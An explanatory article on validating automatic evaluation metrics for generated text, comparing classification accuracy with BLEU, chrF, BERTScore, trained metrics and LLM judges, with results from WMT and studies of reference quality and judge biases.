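# Why automatic metrics for open-ended text are harder to validate than classification accuracy

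## What accuracy measures and what it means to validate a text metric

Automatic evaluation uses a program to score a machine-learning system, without a person reading each result. A classifier assigns every input one label from a fixed list, and the program checks whether that label is correct. Systems that translate, summarise or answer questions produce open-ended text, which means that many different outputs would usually be acceptable for the same input. A metric is any automatic procedure that gives such text a number, for example by counting the words it shares with a human translation or by prompting a language model for a mark out of a hundred.

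Developers use accuracy figures and metric scores for the same decisions, such as which version of a system to train further and which to release, but metric scores need more justification. Someone who reports 94% accuracy has to justify the test items and their labels. For a translation score of 0.84, they also have to justify the scoring procedure, usually by comparing its scores with human ratings and showing that those ratings are sound.

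### Accuracy and its labels

Suppose a test set has n items. For item i the classifier predicts a label p_i and the test set records a correct label y_i. Accuracy is the average of n equality checks:

accuracy = (1/n) × Σ [p_i = y_i]

where the bracket equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they do not. A spam filter that matches the recorded label on 940 of 1,000 messages has an accuracy of 0.94. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that two evaluators who have accepted the same labels will compute the same accuracy from the same predictions. The scoring step adds no error of its own, and nobody needs to run a study to find out whether the equals sign works.

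The labels used to measure accuracy can be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that looked improbable given a trained model's class probabilities. Five workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk then reviewed each flagged item (or a random sample, in the two largest datasets) and chose between the recorded label, the algorithm's suggestion, both and neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five backed the recorded label. About half of the flagged items were errors by this standard. Error rates averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% in QuickDraw (doodles). In ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition in photographs, the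 workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or about 6%.

These rates are lower bounds, because the workers reviewed only the examples the algorithm had flagged. When experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet that included unflagged images, they also found problems with the labels of 16% of the unflagged ones, which raised the estimate for the whole set to about 20%. But only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a clearly better single label. Another 9.1% showed both of the objects offered as labels, so many of the extra "errors" are images that need more than one label.

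Wrong labels can change measured accuracy only by a limited amount, because each one affects a single equality check per classifier. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, measured accuracy differs from accuracy on the correct labels by at most e, and the measured gap between two classifiers is off by at most 2e. With 3% wrong labels, a classifier that leads by more than six points would also lead on the correct labels, but one that leads by four points might not.

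In practice, Northcutt and colleagues found much less disruption than this worst case allows. They compared accuracy on the original labels with accuracy on corrected ones, replacing wrong labels where people agreed on a better one and dropping the items where people did not. The ranking of 34 ImageNet models hardly changed. But on just the images whose labels they had replaced, the large model NASNet fell from first place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned the annotators' systematic mistakes. These images made up 2.9% of the cleaned test set. If they made up about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but a team relying on the original labels would still choose ResNet-50. Label errors can therefore mislead, especially in carelessly labelled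 data, but a team that suspects them can pay for relabelling and run the same equality check again.

Accuracy can also miss what matters when the labels are correct. In 597 of the ImageNet errors, most workers saw both candidate objects in the picture, so a classifier that names the unrecorded one is marked wrong for a true answer. A filter that never marks anything as spam is 95% accurate on mail that is 5% spam. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which applies measurement theory from the social sciences to generative AI, gives a less obvious example. Some tests of mathematical reasoning have perfectly checkable answers, but the scores correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a system's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning skill. Accuracy measures agreement with the labels exactly, but the claim that this agreement reflects the ability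 people care about needs separate evidence, just as it does for text.

### A metric as an estimate

With open-ended output, the scoring step is also open to doubt. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"). A system has translated it as "I don't speak Spanish!", and the example gives this translation a quality score of 25%. An equality check against "We don't speak Italian" would give it zero, which seems fair, but the check would also give zero to "We do not speak Italian". The 25% score is a judgment, and another careful reader might have given the bad translation 10% or 40%.

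In general form, a metric is a function

s = M(x, y, r)

where x is the input, y the output under test, r a reference (a human-written example of a good output) and s the score. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, use a fuller version that adds the evaluation criteria as a further argument and treats everything except the output as optional. A metric that does without r is a reference-free metric. Their scheme also covers functions that take two outputs and return a preference, and functions that take a whole test set and return one score for all of it.

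Let q(x, y) be the quality the evaluator wants to measure. Nobody observes q directly, so the metric M estimates it. The difference between M and q is the scorer's error, which is present even if every input is sound and every reference is flawless. Accuracy has no such error when the goal is agreement with accepted labels, because the equality check computes that agreement exactly.

Metrics fall into three broad families. An overlap metric, such as BLEU for translation, measures how much of the output's wording also occurs in a reference text. A trained metric, such as COMET, is a model trained on past human ratings to predict the rating of a new text. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model prompted to rate or compare outputs.

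### Reliability and validity

Educational testing has faced the same difficulty for more than a century, since nobody can observe a pupil's language proficiency directly either. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the field's two main concepts, reliability and validity, to text metrics. Reliability is how consistent the results are when someone repeats a measurement or another rater makes it. Validity is how well the measurement captures the quality it is meant to capture.

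The formal model for reliability is short. The observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E, which averages out to zero over many repetitions. The reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in scores between systems that comes from true differences:

reliability = var(T) / var(X) = 1 − var(E) / var(X)

If the scores of a group of systems have a variance of 4, and random error accounts for 1, reliability is 0.75. Neither T nor E can be observed, so an evaluator scores the same outputs twice and correlates the two sets of scores. Under mild assumptions, that correlation estimates reliability. An LLM judge may give the same summary different scores on different runs. The choice of test articles adds another kind of random error, which also affects classification accuracy. When one summarisation system scores 0.39 and another 0.42, the evaluator needs to know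 how large these fluctuations are before interpreting the difference.

BLEU gives the same output the same score every time, but so does a program that counts the letters in a translation, and letter counts don't measure quality. A metric can therefore be perfectly repeatable and have no validity. Systematic error undermines validity because it shifts scores in the same direction each time. If a metric favours long answers, a larger test set won't remove that bias and will only make the wrong result look more precise.

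Researchers test whether a metric is valid by carrying out a meta-evaluation. They collect outputs from several systems, have a panel of people rate them, and run the metric on the same outputs. Then they compute a statistic, called the meta-metric, that summarises how well the two sets of scores agree. Human ratings are the standard because the ultimate goal is text that is valuable to people, as Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) write in *Evaluation of Text Generation*.

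This evidence is weaker than it may look, because the panel's ratings are also measurements, with random error from raters who disagree with each other or rate inconsistently. Xiao and colleagues cite the classical result that the correlation between two measurements cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a metric has a reliability of 0.9 and a panel has a reliability of 0.5, their correlation can be at most √0.45, or about 0.67. An observed correlation of 0.6 could then mean that the metric is nearly as good as the comparison can show. If the panel were very reliable, the same correlation would point to a real fault in the metric.

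Agreement with a panel also does not establish what the metric and the panel have in common. If a metric claims to score coherence and relevance separately but the two scores rise and fall together, both may reflect one general impression. Xiao and colleagues examined 16 summarisation metrics and found this sort of blurring between criteria in the human ratings, and reliability problems in the metrics that used language models. Wallach and colleagues regard a comparison with labelled data as one narrow kind of evidence among several. They would also ask, for instance, whether the scores predict something outside the test that ought to depend on the quality being measured. They argue that abstract qualities have no directly observable, universally agreed scores to check against, and that widespread use of a set of labels does not show that anyone has validated it.

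### Single outputs and whole systems

A meta-evaluation can compare a metric's scores with human judgments at two levels. At the segment level, it tests whether the metric ranks single outputs, such as several translations of one paragraph, as people do. At the system level, it tests whether the metric ranks whole systems as people do, using their average scores over a test set. Averaging cancels much of the random error, so a metric that is too noisy to trust on a single paragraph can still put two systems in the right order, but averaging does not remove systematic error. A team choosing between two translation systems needs a metric validated at the system level, while a publisher deciding whether a particular translation can go out unchecked needs one validated at the segment level.

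Much of the evidence on both comes from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. WMT has organised shared tasks since 2006, according to *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), and has tested metrics since 2008. Each year research teams submit metrics, and the organisers rank them by how well their scores for that year's translations agree with human ratings.

The 2025 results show why a claim about a metric's agreement with humans should name the level, since different metrics led at the system and segment levels. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics, including their own baselines, on 16 language pairs with around 20 translation systems for each. Strong LLM judges led at the system level. Older reference-based metrics took the top places at the segment level, including chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, and BERTScore, which compares numerical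 representations of words. The organisers called this surprising and asked for further analysis, so it would be rash to conclude that character counting is a better way to evaluate a paragraph.

Metric developers have not always tested at both levels. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) describes how well-known metrics were first validated. BLEU and ROUGE, an overlap metric for summaries, were validated only at the system level, BERTScore at both levels, and Prometheus, an LLM judge, at the segment level. Nearly all of the original papers reported good correlations, but the figures cannot be compared directly because the tasks, datasets and correlation statistics also differed.

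### A difference of degree

Some language model outputs can be scored much like labels. Sebastian Raschka names multiple-choice answers, exact numbers and code that an evaluator can execute. Scoring these may still require a rule for extracting the answer, because "Madison" and "The capital is Madison" give the same answer but would fail an equality check. Once people accept the rule, scoring is as mechanical as it is for a spam filter.

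Evaluators can also turn a graded judgement into a label. For its October 2026 edition, WMT (2026) added a task in which a program must decide whether a translation is free of errors. Correct decisions are easy to count, but the labels come from human annotators who marked errors in the translations, so any doubt about their judgement also applies to the labels.

Classification labels are also open to doubt. Even with photographs of objects, the experts who reviewed ImageNet agreed at first on only 77% of the images and had to settle the rest in discussion. Labels such as "toxic" depend even more on judgment. Wallach and colleagues work through the related case of text that demeans social groups. Before anyone can label a sentence, someone has to decide which groups to include and what counts as demeaning them. One possible definition is a list of linguistic patterns, such as likening a group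 to an animal or a disease. A colleague might object that the list omits common slurs, and disabled people might object that it omits being called "inspirational". Someone must also decide whether linguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers will do the labelling, and the three may well disagree.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, left much of this open. Wallach and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers were given only a high-level definition of a stereotype and had to use their own judgement on, for example, whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one. Two workers could both follow the instructions and give the same sentence opposite labels. A classifier's 90% accuracy on such labels would depend on which workers supplied them, much as a translation metric's correlation with human ratings depends on who does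 the rating.

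## Many correct outputs, few references: how overlap metrics misjudge text

A spam message has one correct label, but a foreign text has many acceptable translations, and a test set usually records only one of them. Suppose the reference for a sentence is "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday". Another translator might write "panel" for "committee", "turned down" or "voted down" for "rejected", and "plan" for "proposal", and might put "on Monday" at the beginning. Those choices alone give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 sentences, all acceptable in most contexts. A passage of ten such sentences has about 63 trillion acceptable versions.

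Translators differ even where they have little freedom, such as in rendering names. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) found that human translators rendered names identically about 80% of the time when translating from Romance languages and about 60% of the time from Arabic and Chinese.

*Machine Translation Evaluation* (Papineni, 2002) starts from the observation that translation has no single gold standard. It proposes an overlap metric that measures how close an output comes to one or more references and relies on averages over many sentences.

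### How BLEU scores a translation

For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) computes a precision p_n, the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n adjacent words) that also occur in a reference. It clips the counts, so each n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. For the output "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat", clipping lowers the one-word precision from 7/7 to 2/7, because "the" occurs only twice in the reference.

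The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference, or of the reference closest in length if there are several. The penalty is necessary because precision does not measure what the output leaves out. The two-word output "of the" can have perfect one-word and two-word precision, but against a 16-word reference its brevity penalty is e^(−7), or about 0.0009.

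The table applies the formula to two translations of the committee sentence, ignoring capital letters. One reverses the meaning and the other is correct.

| | "The committee accepted the proposal on Monday" | "On Monday the panel turned the plan down" |
|---|---|---|
| One-word matches | 6/7 | 4/8 |
| Two-word matches | 4/6 | 1/7 |
| Three-word matches | 2/5 | 0/6 |
| Four-word matches | 1/4 | 0/5 |
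| BLEU | 0.49 | 0 |

Neither output is shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1 for both. The four precisions of the wrong translation multiply to about 0.057, and the fourth root of that gives a score of 0.49. The correct translation has no three-word match, which makes the product, and therefore its score, zero. Software often avoids this by smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive numbers. In a common scheme, the first zero becomes a half and the next a quarter, which raises the correct translation's score to 0.13, still far below the wrong one's.

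A second reference can fix this case. Adding "On Monday the panel turned down the plan" raises the correct translation's score to 0.61 and leaves the wrong one's at 0.49. But "The motion failed in committee on Monday" would still score 0 without smoothing.

### Do the errors average out?

Papineni and colleagues did not intend BLEU for single sentences. In their example, a system writes "East Asian economy" when all the references have "economy of East Asia", and loses its longer matches. They argue that such mismatches should average out over a test set if every system is scored against the same references and those references come from translators with different styles. BLEU adds up the matches over all sentences before computing the precisions, which also makes precisions of zero rare.

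In an early test on Chinese-to-English news, BLEU ranked three machine systems and two human translators in the same order as human judges did. The test was easy because it mostly required telling poor machine translation from human work. The best machine scored 0.093 and the better human translator 0.257. The absolute score means little, since even 0.257 went to a native English speaker whose work the judges rated highest. With four references instead of two, the same translator's score rose to 0.347, so BLEU scores are comparable only when the references are the same.

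Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, show how much variation BLEU cannot detect. They took a machine translation of 18 words and punctuation marks that begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". Ten of its 17 adjacent pairs occur in at least one of four reference translations, and cutting the sentence at the other seven leaves eight pieces. Every match lies inside one piece, so shuffling the pieces cannot lower the score. The pieces can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders, including one that starts "which will he was, when taken". In general, a sentence of k words with b matching pairs has (k − b)! such orderings. For some sentences from one of the leading systems of 2005, the number exceeded 10^73.

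Words that match no reference can also be replaced with other unmatched words without changing the score. In this example, "when" and "taken" could become "black" and "helicopters". BLEU gives every matched word equal weight, so dropping a key noun lowers the score no more than dropping an article.

These figures describe differences that BLEU cannot detect, but give little indication of how often it misjudges translations. No translation system shuffles phrases at random, and the number of reorderings that leave the score unchanged shrinks as a translation gets closer to a reference. Synonyms are a more practical problem. Callison-Burch and colleagues compare two real outputs for a sentence about an Iranian minister who would boycott a conference. One leaves out the boycott and is hard to follow. The other is clear, but has "will not attend" where the reference has "would boycott", and "interfering"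 where it has "meddling". Both have 15 three-word matches, and the garbled output has more one-word matches, 27 against 24. Two judges gave the garbled output 3 and 2 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, and the clear one 5 and 4.

The clear translation came from an entry that human judges ranked first and BLEU ranked sixth in a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems. BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in the human scores for meaning across all seven entries, but 87% when that entry was excluded. English speakers had produced the entry by choosing among machine-translated phrases and editing the result, whereas the other six came from fully automatic systems of the same type, trained on the same data. Papineni and colleagues' argument seems to hold for systems that write alike, because differences from the references affect their scores similarly. A system that consistently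 words things differently from the references loses matches in sentence after sentence, so BLEU's error does not average out.

### More references, or different ones

A single reference can be misleading, and the obvious remedy is to collect more. In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) scored one Czech translation of the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" against each of 13 good references. Its BLEU score, on a scale of 0 to 100, ranged from 10 to 100. The score was lowest against the best human translation, because that translation had restructured the sentence.

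Zouhar and Bojar measured the benefit of extra references on English-to-Czech news, using four human translations of each segment. Two came from ordinary vendors, one from a high-quality vendor and one from translation scholars. They scored machine translations with six metrics and compared the results with human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. At the segment level, the average tau was 0.129 with the weakest reference and 0.154 with the best single one. Averaging each metric's scores over all four references raised it to 0.166. When the researchers drew references from a larger pool that included edited versions, the gains were largest up to about seven references and negligible after that. Even with extra references, the correlations were too low to make these metrics dependable on single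 segments.

Each added reference improves coverage less than the one before. Suppose each reference independently has a 30% chance of containing a certain acceptable phrase. One reference then misses the phrase 70% of the time, two miss it 49% of the time and seven miss it 8% of the time. An eighth would improve coverage by only about 2.5 percentage points. But if the phrase is unusual and has a 1% chance of appearing in each reference, seven references still miss it 93% of the time. A few references are therefore enough to cover the common wordings, but covering the rare ones would take more references than anyone could afford to collect.

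References are not independent of one another. Human translators tend to follow the word order and vocabulary of the source text, which gives translations a recognisable style called translationese. If every reference has this style, a system that writes more natural German or Czech will overlap less with all of them.

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested this on 22 English-to-German systems from WMT 2019. They commissioned a second professional translation of the test set and asked linguists to paraphrase both references as much as possible without changing the meaning. Replacing the original WMT reference with its paraphrase raised the tau between BLEU and the human ranking of systems from 0.72 to 0.79. On the WMT 2018 systems, paraphrasing raised tau from 0.75 to 0.91 for BLEU, from 0.76 to 0.82 for chrF, and from 0.80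 to 0.90 for BERTScore. On the 2019 systems, using both professional translations together gave BLEU a tau of 0.75, no better than the second translation alone at 0.76. Adding the paraphrases to the pair left it at 0.75, probably because most phrases that match a paraphrase also match a standard reference.

Paraphrasing the references changed which phrases matched most often. With standard references, the most frequent four-token match for the winning 2019 system was "sagte er" ("he said") with its surrounding punctuation. With paraphrased references, the top matches were phrases such as "Erdbeben der Stärke 7,5" ("7.5 magnitude earthquake"), which carry more of the meaning. BLEU scores fell from over 40 to about 15, but the ranking of systems improved.

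Freitag and colleagues also compared three versions of a translation system. The first learned only from existing translations. The second added a model that rewrote the output to sound more natural, and the third added training data made by machine-translating German text into English. Both additions are known to reduce translationese.

| | Existing translations only | With rewriting | With back-translation |
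|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0–100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, standard reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

A team using the standard reference would have kept the version that people liked least. The paraphrased reference puts the versions in the right order, but by margins of only 0.2 points. Freitag and colleagues wonder whether earlier researchers discarded good methods because they relied on standard references.

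The two studies seem to conflict. Zouhar and Bojar found that several references help and that a heavily restructured one can hurt, while Freitag and colleagues found roughly the reverse. The most likely explanation is that Zouhar and Bojar looked at single segments and Freitag and colleagues at whole systems. On one segment, the chance wording of a single reference can outweigh everything else in the score, and averaging over references reduces that noise. A test set of about 2,000 sentences already averages out most of the noise, but the style that the references share still affects the scores. An older experiment that Zouhar and Bojar cite is consistent with this explanation. It found that 3,000 sentences with one reference each were about as useful as 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven.

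A more expert or more accurate translation can make a worse reference. In the Czech data, the scholars' version cost the most but gave an average tau of 0.147, below the high-quality vendor's 0.154. In the German data, the paraphrased WMT reference made BLEU more reliable than the original did, even though human raters scored it as slightly less accurate, at 81.8 against 85.3. A team buying references therefore has to test how well metrics perform with them. For small budgets, Zouhar and Bojar found it better to upgrade the references for some segments than to buy a second cheap reference for every segment.

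### Softer matching: chrF and BERTScore

Another approach is to keep the references and relax the definition of a match. The character sequences that chrF matches are usually up to six characters long. The metric combines precision P (how much of the output occurs in the reference) with recall R (how much of the reference occurs in the output), and its standard version gives recall more weight:

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

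Matching character sequences gives partial credit for different forms of a word. BLEU treats "rejects" and "rejected" as different words, but four of the five three-character sequences in "rejects" also occur in "rejected". This is especially useful in languages such as Czech, where nouns and verbs have many endings. It doesn't help with synonyms. "Turned down" shares no three-character sequence with "rejected", while "accepted" shares "ted", so by this measure the opposite is slightly closer to "rejected" than the synonym is.

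*BERTScore* (2019) introduced a metric that compares meanings more directly. A language model called BERT, or a relative of it, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. Tokens used in similar ways get similar lists. The metric measures the similarity s_ij between output token i and reference token j by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It then pairs each token with its closest counterpart. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), which uses BERTScore to check generated text about air quality during the Los Angeles wildfires, gives the formulas for an output of m tokens and a reference of n:

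P = (1/m) × Σ_i max_j s_ij

R = (1/n) × Σ_j max_i s_ij

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Embedding-based metrics can give credit for "panel" where the reference has "committee", or "plan" where it has "proposal". But words with opposite meanings also occur in similar contexts. Oliva and colleagues note that sentences with opposite meanings, such as a sentence and its negation, may get similar representations. They add that a text can score well because it is structured like the reference, even if its facts are wrong.

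In the committee example, suppose that each of the six words shared by the wrong translation and the reference has a similarity of 1, and that "accepted" has a similarity of 0.8 to "rejected". Precision and recall are then both 6.8/7, or about 0.97, because averaging over tokens gives the one wrong word little weight. The correct paraphrase would need an F1 above 0.97 to score higher, although half of its words do not occur in the reference and the other half appear in different positions.

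BERTScore also depends on the model that supplies its embeddings. According to the *BERTScore* paper, no configuration clearly outperforms the rest, and the multilingual version is less stable for languages with little training data.

### When the reference is poor

All these metrics treat the reference as the standard, so a bad reference should make their scores less reliable. The 2025 WMT evaluation offers a rough test, because human annotators rated the reference translations alongside the machine outputs without assuming the references were correct. In five language pairs, including English to Arabic and English to Icelandic, the reference ranked alone at the top. In three others, it ranked between 9th and 11th of 19 for English to Russian, between 11th and 13th of 19 for English to Chinese, and between 9th and 12th of 21 for Czech to German.

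Lavie and colleagues compared each metric's system-level agreement with human raters in the two groups. In the pairs with poor references, agreement was 0.151 lower for BLEU, 0.152 lower for chrF and 0.148 lower for BERTScore. YiSi-1, another metric based on numerical representations of words, had the largest drop, at 0.163. Agreement dropped by only 0.043 for COMET, which uses the source text as well as the reference.

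Some of the difference may come from the languages themselves. Several language models that judged the translations without seeing the references did much better in the group with poor references, by as much as 0.20. Reference quality cannot explain that, but Russian, Chinese and German may be easier for these models than Icelandic or Egyptian Arabic. The overlap and embedding metrics did worse in the same languages where these models did better, so poor references are a plausible cause of the metrics' decline. But because the languages may also affect the metrics, the figure of about 0.15 is not a clean estimate of the damage from poor references.

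### Scoring without a reference

If references are incomplete, stylistically biased and sometimes worse than the output under test, evaluators might do better without them. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, add that references are expensive and, for some tasks, hard to write. Dialogue is the standard example, because two good replies to "How was your weekend?" may share no content words. A service that translates web pages on demand has no human translation of each page to compare with. Some qualities can also be judged without a reference. For example, an evaluator can check whether a summary is faithful by comparing it with the original article.

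Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, object that such a metric amounts to one generation model's opinion of another. A translation system works by scoring possible outputs y for an input x and searching for one with a high score. A reference-free metric M(x, y) also scores outputs given only the input, so anyone can turn it into a translation system by searching for the output it scores highest:

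g(x) = argmax over y of M(x, y)

By definition, no other system can beat g on this metric. Other systems can raise their scores by becoming more like g, whether or not that makes them better. With a reference-based metric, a system cannot run this exact search while producing its output, because it cannot see the reference.

Deutsch and colleagues searched for the outputs that would score highest on two translation metrics and one summarisation metric. Exact search is impractical, so they used shortcuts, such as generating a list of candidate translations and keeping the one the metric scored highest. For German to English, their outputs scored 0.478 on the metric COMET-QE, compared with 0.347 for the highest-scoring WMT 2019 entry. But on reference-based metrics, these outputs were often only average or worse. One German sentence describes a man who isn't ill but has a bad hangover ("Kater",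 which also means tomcat). The metric Prism-src, which scores a translation by its probability under a translation model, scored a version in which he has "one powerful cat" higher (−0.4) than the correct human translation (−1.6).

Human translations generally scored poorly on Prism-src. For German to English, only one machine system scored lower. Deutsch and colleagues then used the outputs that each metric scored highest as references, and measured how close every system came to them with BERTScore. The resulting system scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with Prism-src and 0.92 with COMET-QE. In effect, these metrics compare translations with a machine-written reference, so a translation better than that reference would lose points for differing from it. Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose how a system behaves, not to measure progress on a task.

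The formal argument proves less than it seems to, because true quality q(x, y) is also a function of the input and the output alone. A metric that matched it perfectly would have a "favourite output" too, and that output would be the best translation. The problem is the metric's errors, and how much they matter depends on the metric. COMET-QE, which learned from human ratings, showed less bias against human translations than Prism-src did. Deutsch and colleagues had no new human ratings, so their evidence that the optimised outputs were mediocre comes from reference-based metrics, which have faults of their own. They also cite an earlier study of Prism-src that found no sign that similarity to its own outputs distorted its ranking of systems. A single human reference is also one person's opinion, but it doesn't come from a machine that may share the tested system's mistakes.

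More recent results suggest that a reference improves even strong metrics. Two entries in the 2025 WMT evaluation had versions with and without references. TASER, which prompts a reasoning model to assess a translation, had a system-level agreement with human raters of 0.846 with the reference and 0.833 without it, and a segment-level agreement of 0.549 against 0.499. For MetricX-25, a trained metric, the figures were 0.727 against 0.681 for systems and 0.539 against 0.524 for segments. The same evaluation had no references for English to Italian or English to Maasai, so the organisers could compare systems for those pairs only with metrics that worked without references.

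## Trained metrics and language models as judges

BLEU's formula is short enough to check by hand, and a reader can trace a low score to the phrases that failed to match. Trained metrics and LLM judges replace the formula with a neural network. They can match "turned down" with "rejected", but their scores are harder to explain, and they are prone to the same kinds of errors as language models.

### Fitting a metric to past ratings

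Developers fit a trained metric by regression. Given N past outputs with human ratings h_i, they adjust a model f, typically by minimising the average squared difference between its predictions and the ratings:

loss = (1/N) × Σ (f(x_i, y_i, r_i) − h_i)²

COMET's standard version starts from a multilingual encoder, which turns text into numbers as BERT does. It encodes the source, the translation and the reference separately and compares the translation's numbers with those of the other two. A small network converts the result into a score.

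MetricX-25 processes the source, the translation and any reference together as one input, which also specifies the languages and the type of human rating to predict. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe building it at Google from Gemma 3, a general-purpose language model with 12 billion parameters. They turned the model into an encoder, averaged its internal representations over the whole input and added a final layer that outputs a single number.

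The training ratings came from the WMT evaluations and were mainly of two types. Direct assessments are scores from 0 to 100, mostly from non-experts, and cover nearly 50 language pairs. MQM scores, which cover only seven pairs, come from professional translators who mark each error. A minor error generally adds 1 point and a major error 5, so lower scores are better. Juraska and colleagues trained first on direct assessments and then on an equal mixture of both types. They added artificial examples of failures that are rare in the real data, such as fluent translations unrelated to the source.

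What the metric learns depends on whose ratings it is trained on. On English-to-German translations from 2024, a version trained only on direct assessments agreed with professional annotators about how to rank two translations 50.4% of the time. Training only on MQM scores raised this to 54.7%, and the two-stage mixture reached 55.7%. On nine language pairs with ratings from 0 to 100, the difference was small, with the direct-assessment version at 54.7% and the MQM version at 54.2%.

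Few applications have ten years of ratings to learn from. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fitted metrics to fewer than 100 human ratings by limiting how much had to be learned from them. A language model proposed evaluation criteria and scored outputs on them, and a regression combined these scores with existing metrics chosen from a collection of 48. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, Kendall's tau with human feedback ranged from 0.15 for code completion to 0.38 for product descriptions. Training a smaller language model directly on the ratings gave a tau of only 0.05 on both tasks. The method still depends heavily on the judge. For travel plans, tau was 0.37 with Qwen3-32B and −0.03 with GPT-4o-mini, though both figures are uncertain because the dataset has only 72 plans.

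### How a language model gives a score

An LLM judge needs no fitting. The evaluator writes a prompt containing the task, the output and some instructions, and a program extracts the score from the model's reply. The evaluator can ask for a rating of a single output, on a scale such as 1 to 10, or show the model two outputs and ask which is better. In pairwise comparisons, a system's score is the share it wins.

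A probability-weighted rating uses more of the information in the model. Before a language model writes its next token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, including each mark on the scale. The evaluator multiplies each mark k by its probability p(k) and adds the results:

score = Σ k × p(k)

Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to the marks 7, 8 and 9 for one answer, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for another. The most likely mark is 8 for both, but the weighted scores are 7.7 and 8.2.

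Ordinary single ratings lose such differences and add random error. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models rate a preferred and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts. Each model rated every response ten times, with only the random seed changing. Even for the most stable judges, such as Qwen2.5 70B, only 70–80% of the ratings matched the judge's own most frequent rating for that response, and for the least stable, only 40–50% did.

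The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale. On a scale of 1 to 10, preferred responses usually scored above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B gave rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. Ties were therefore common. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied in 42.5%. Moving to ten points reduced its ties to about 27%.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always writes its most likely token, removes most of the randomness but not the ties. Probability-weighted ratings address both problems, and in Girrbach and colleagues' tests they raised average accuracy on pairwise benchmarks by up to five percentage points. They did not work for Prometheus, a model trained specifically for evaluation, because it failed to follow the prompt. The 5,000 preferences came from GPT-4, so the tie figures show how finely the judges distinguish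 responses but are weak evidence of how well they agree with people.

### Order of presentation

Having a language model choose between two candidates avoids the problem of scores bunching together on a scale, but it introduces a bias towards one position. The model processes both candidates as one sequence, so the context around each text depends on which comes first. Since swapping the candidates doesn't change which is better, a changed verdict shows, without any human ratings, that the judge was wrong at least once.

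*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four language models wrote the summaries, and four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the least affected judge (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% for the most affected (DeepSeek-V3.1).

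The preferred position depended on the prompt's layout. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. With the article at the end, the figures were 7% and 25.5%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that position decides the verdict when a judge can't tell which summary is better. That is plausible, but the pairs whose verdicts changed were hardly more alike than the others.

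Random inconsistency alone cannot explain the highest rates of changed verdicts. If a judge picks a particular answer with probability p regardless of its position, and its two verdicts are independent, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that verdicts changed for 55.4% of pairs across four open models, and for 78.8% with Gemma 2 as the judge.

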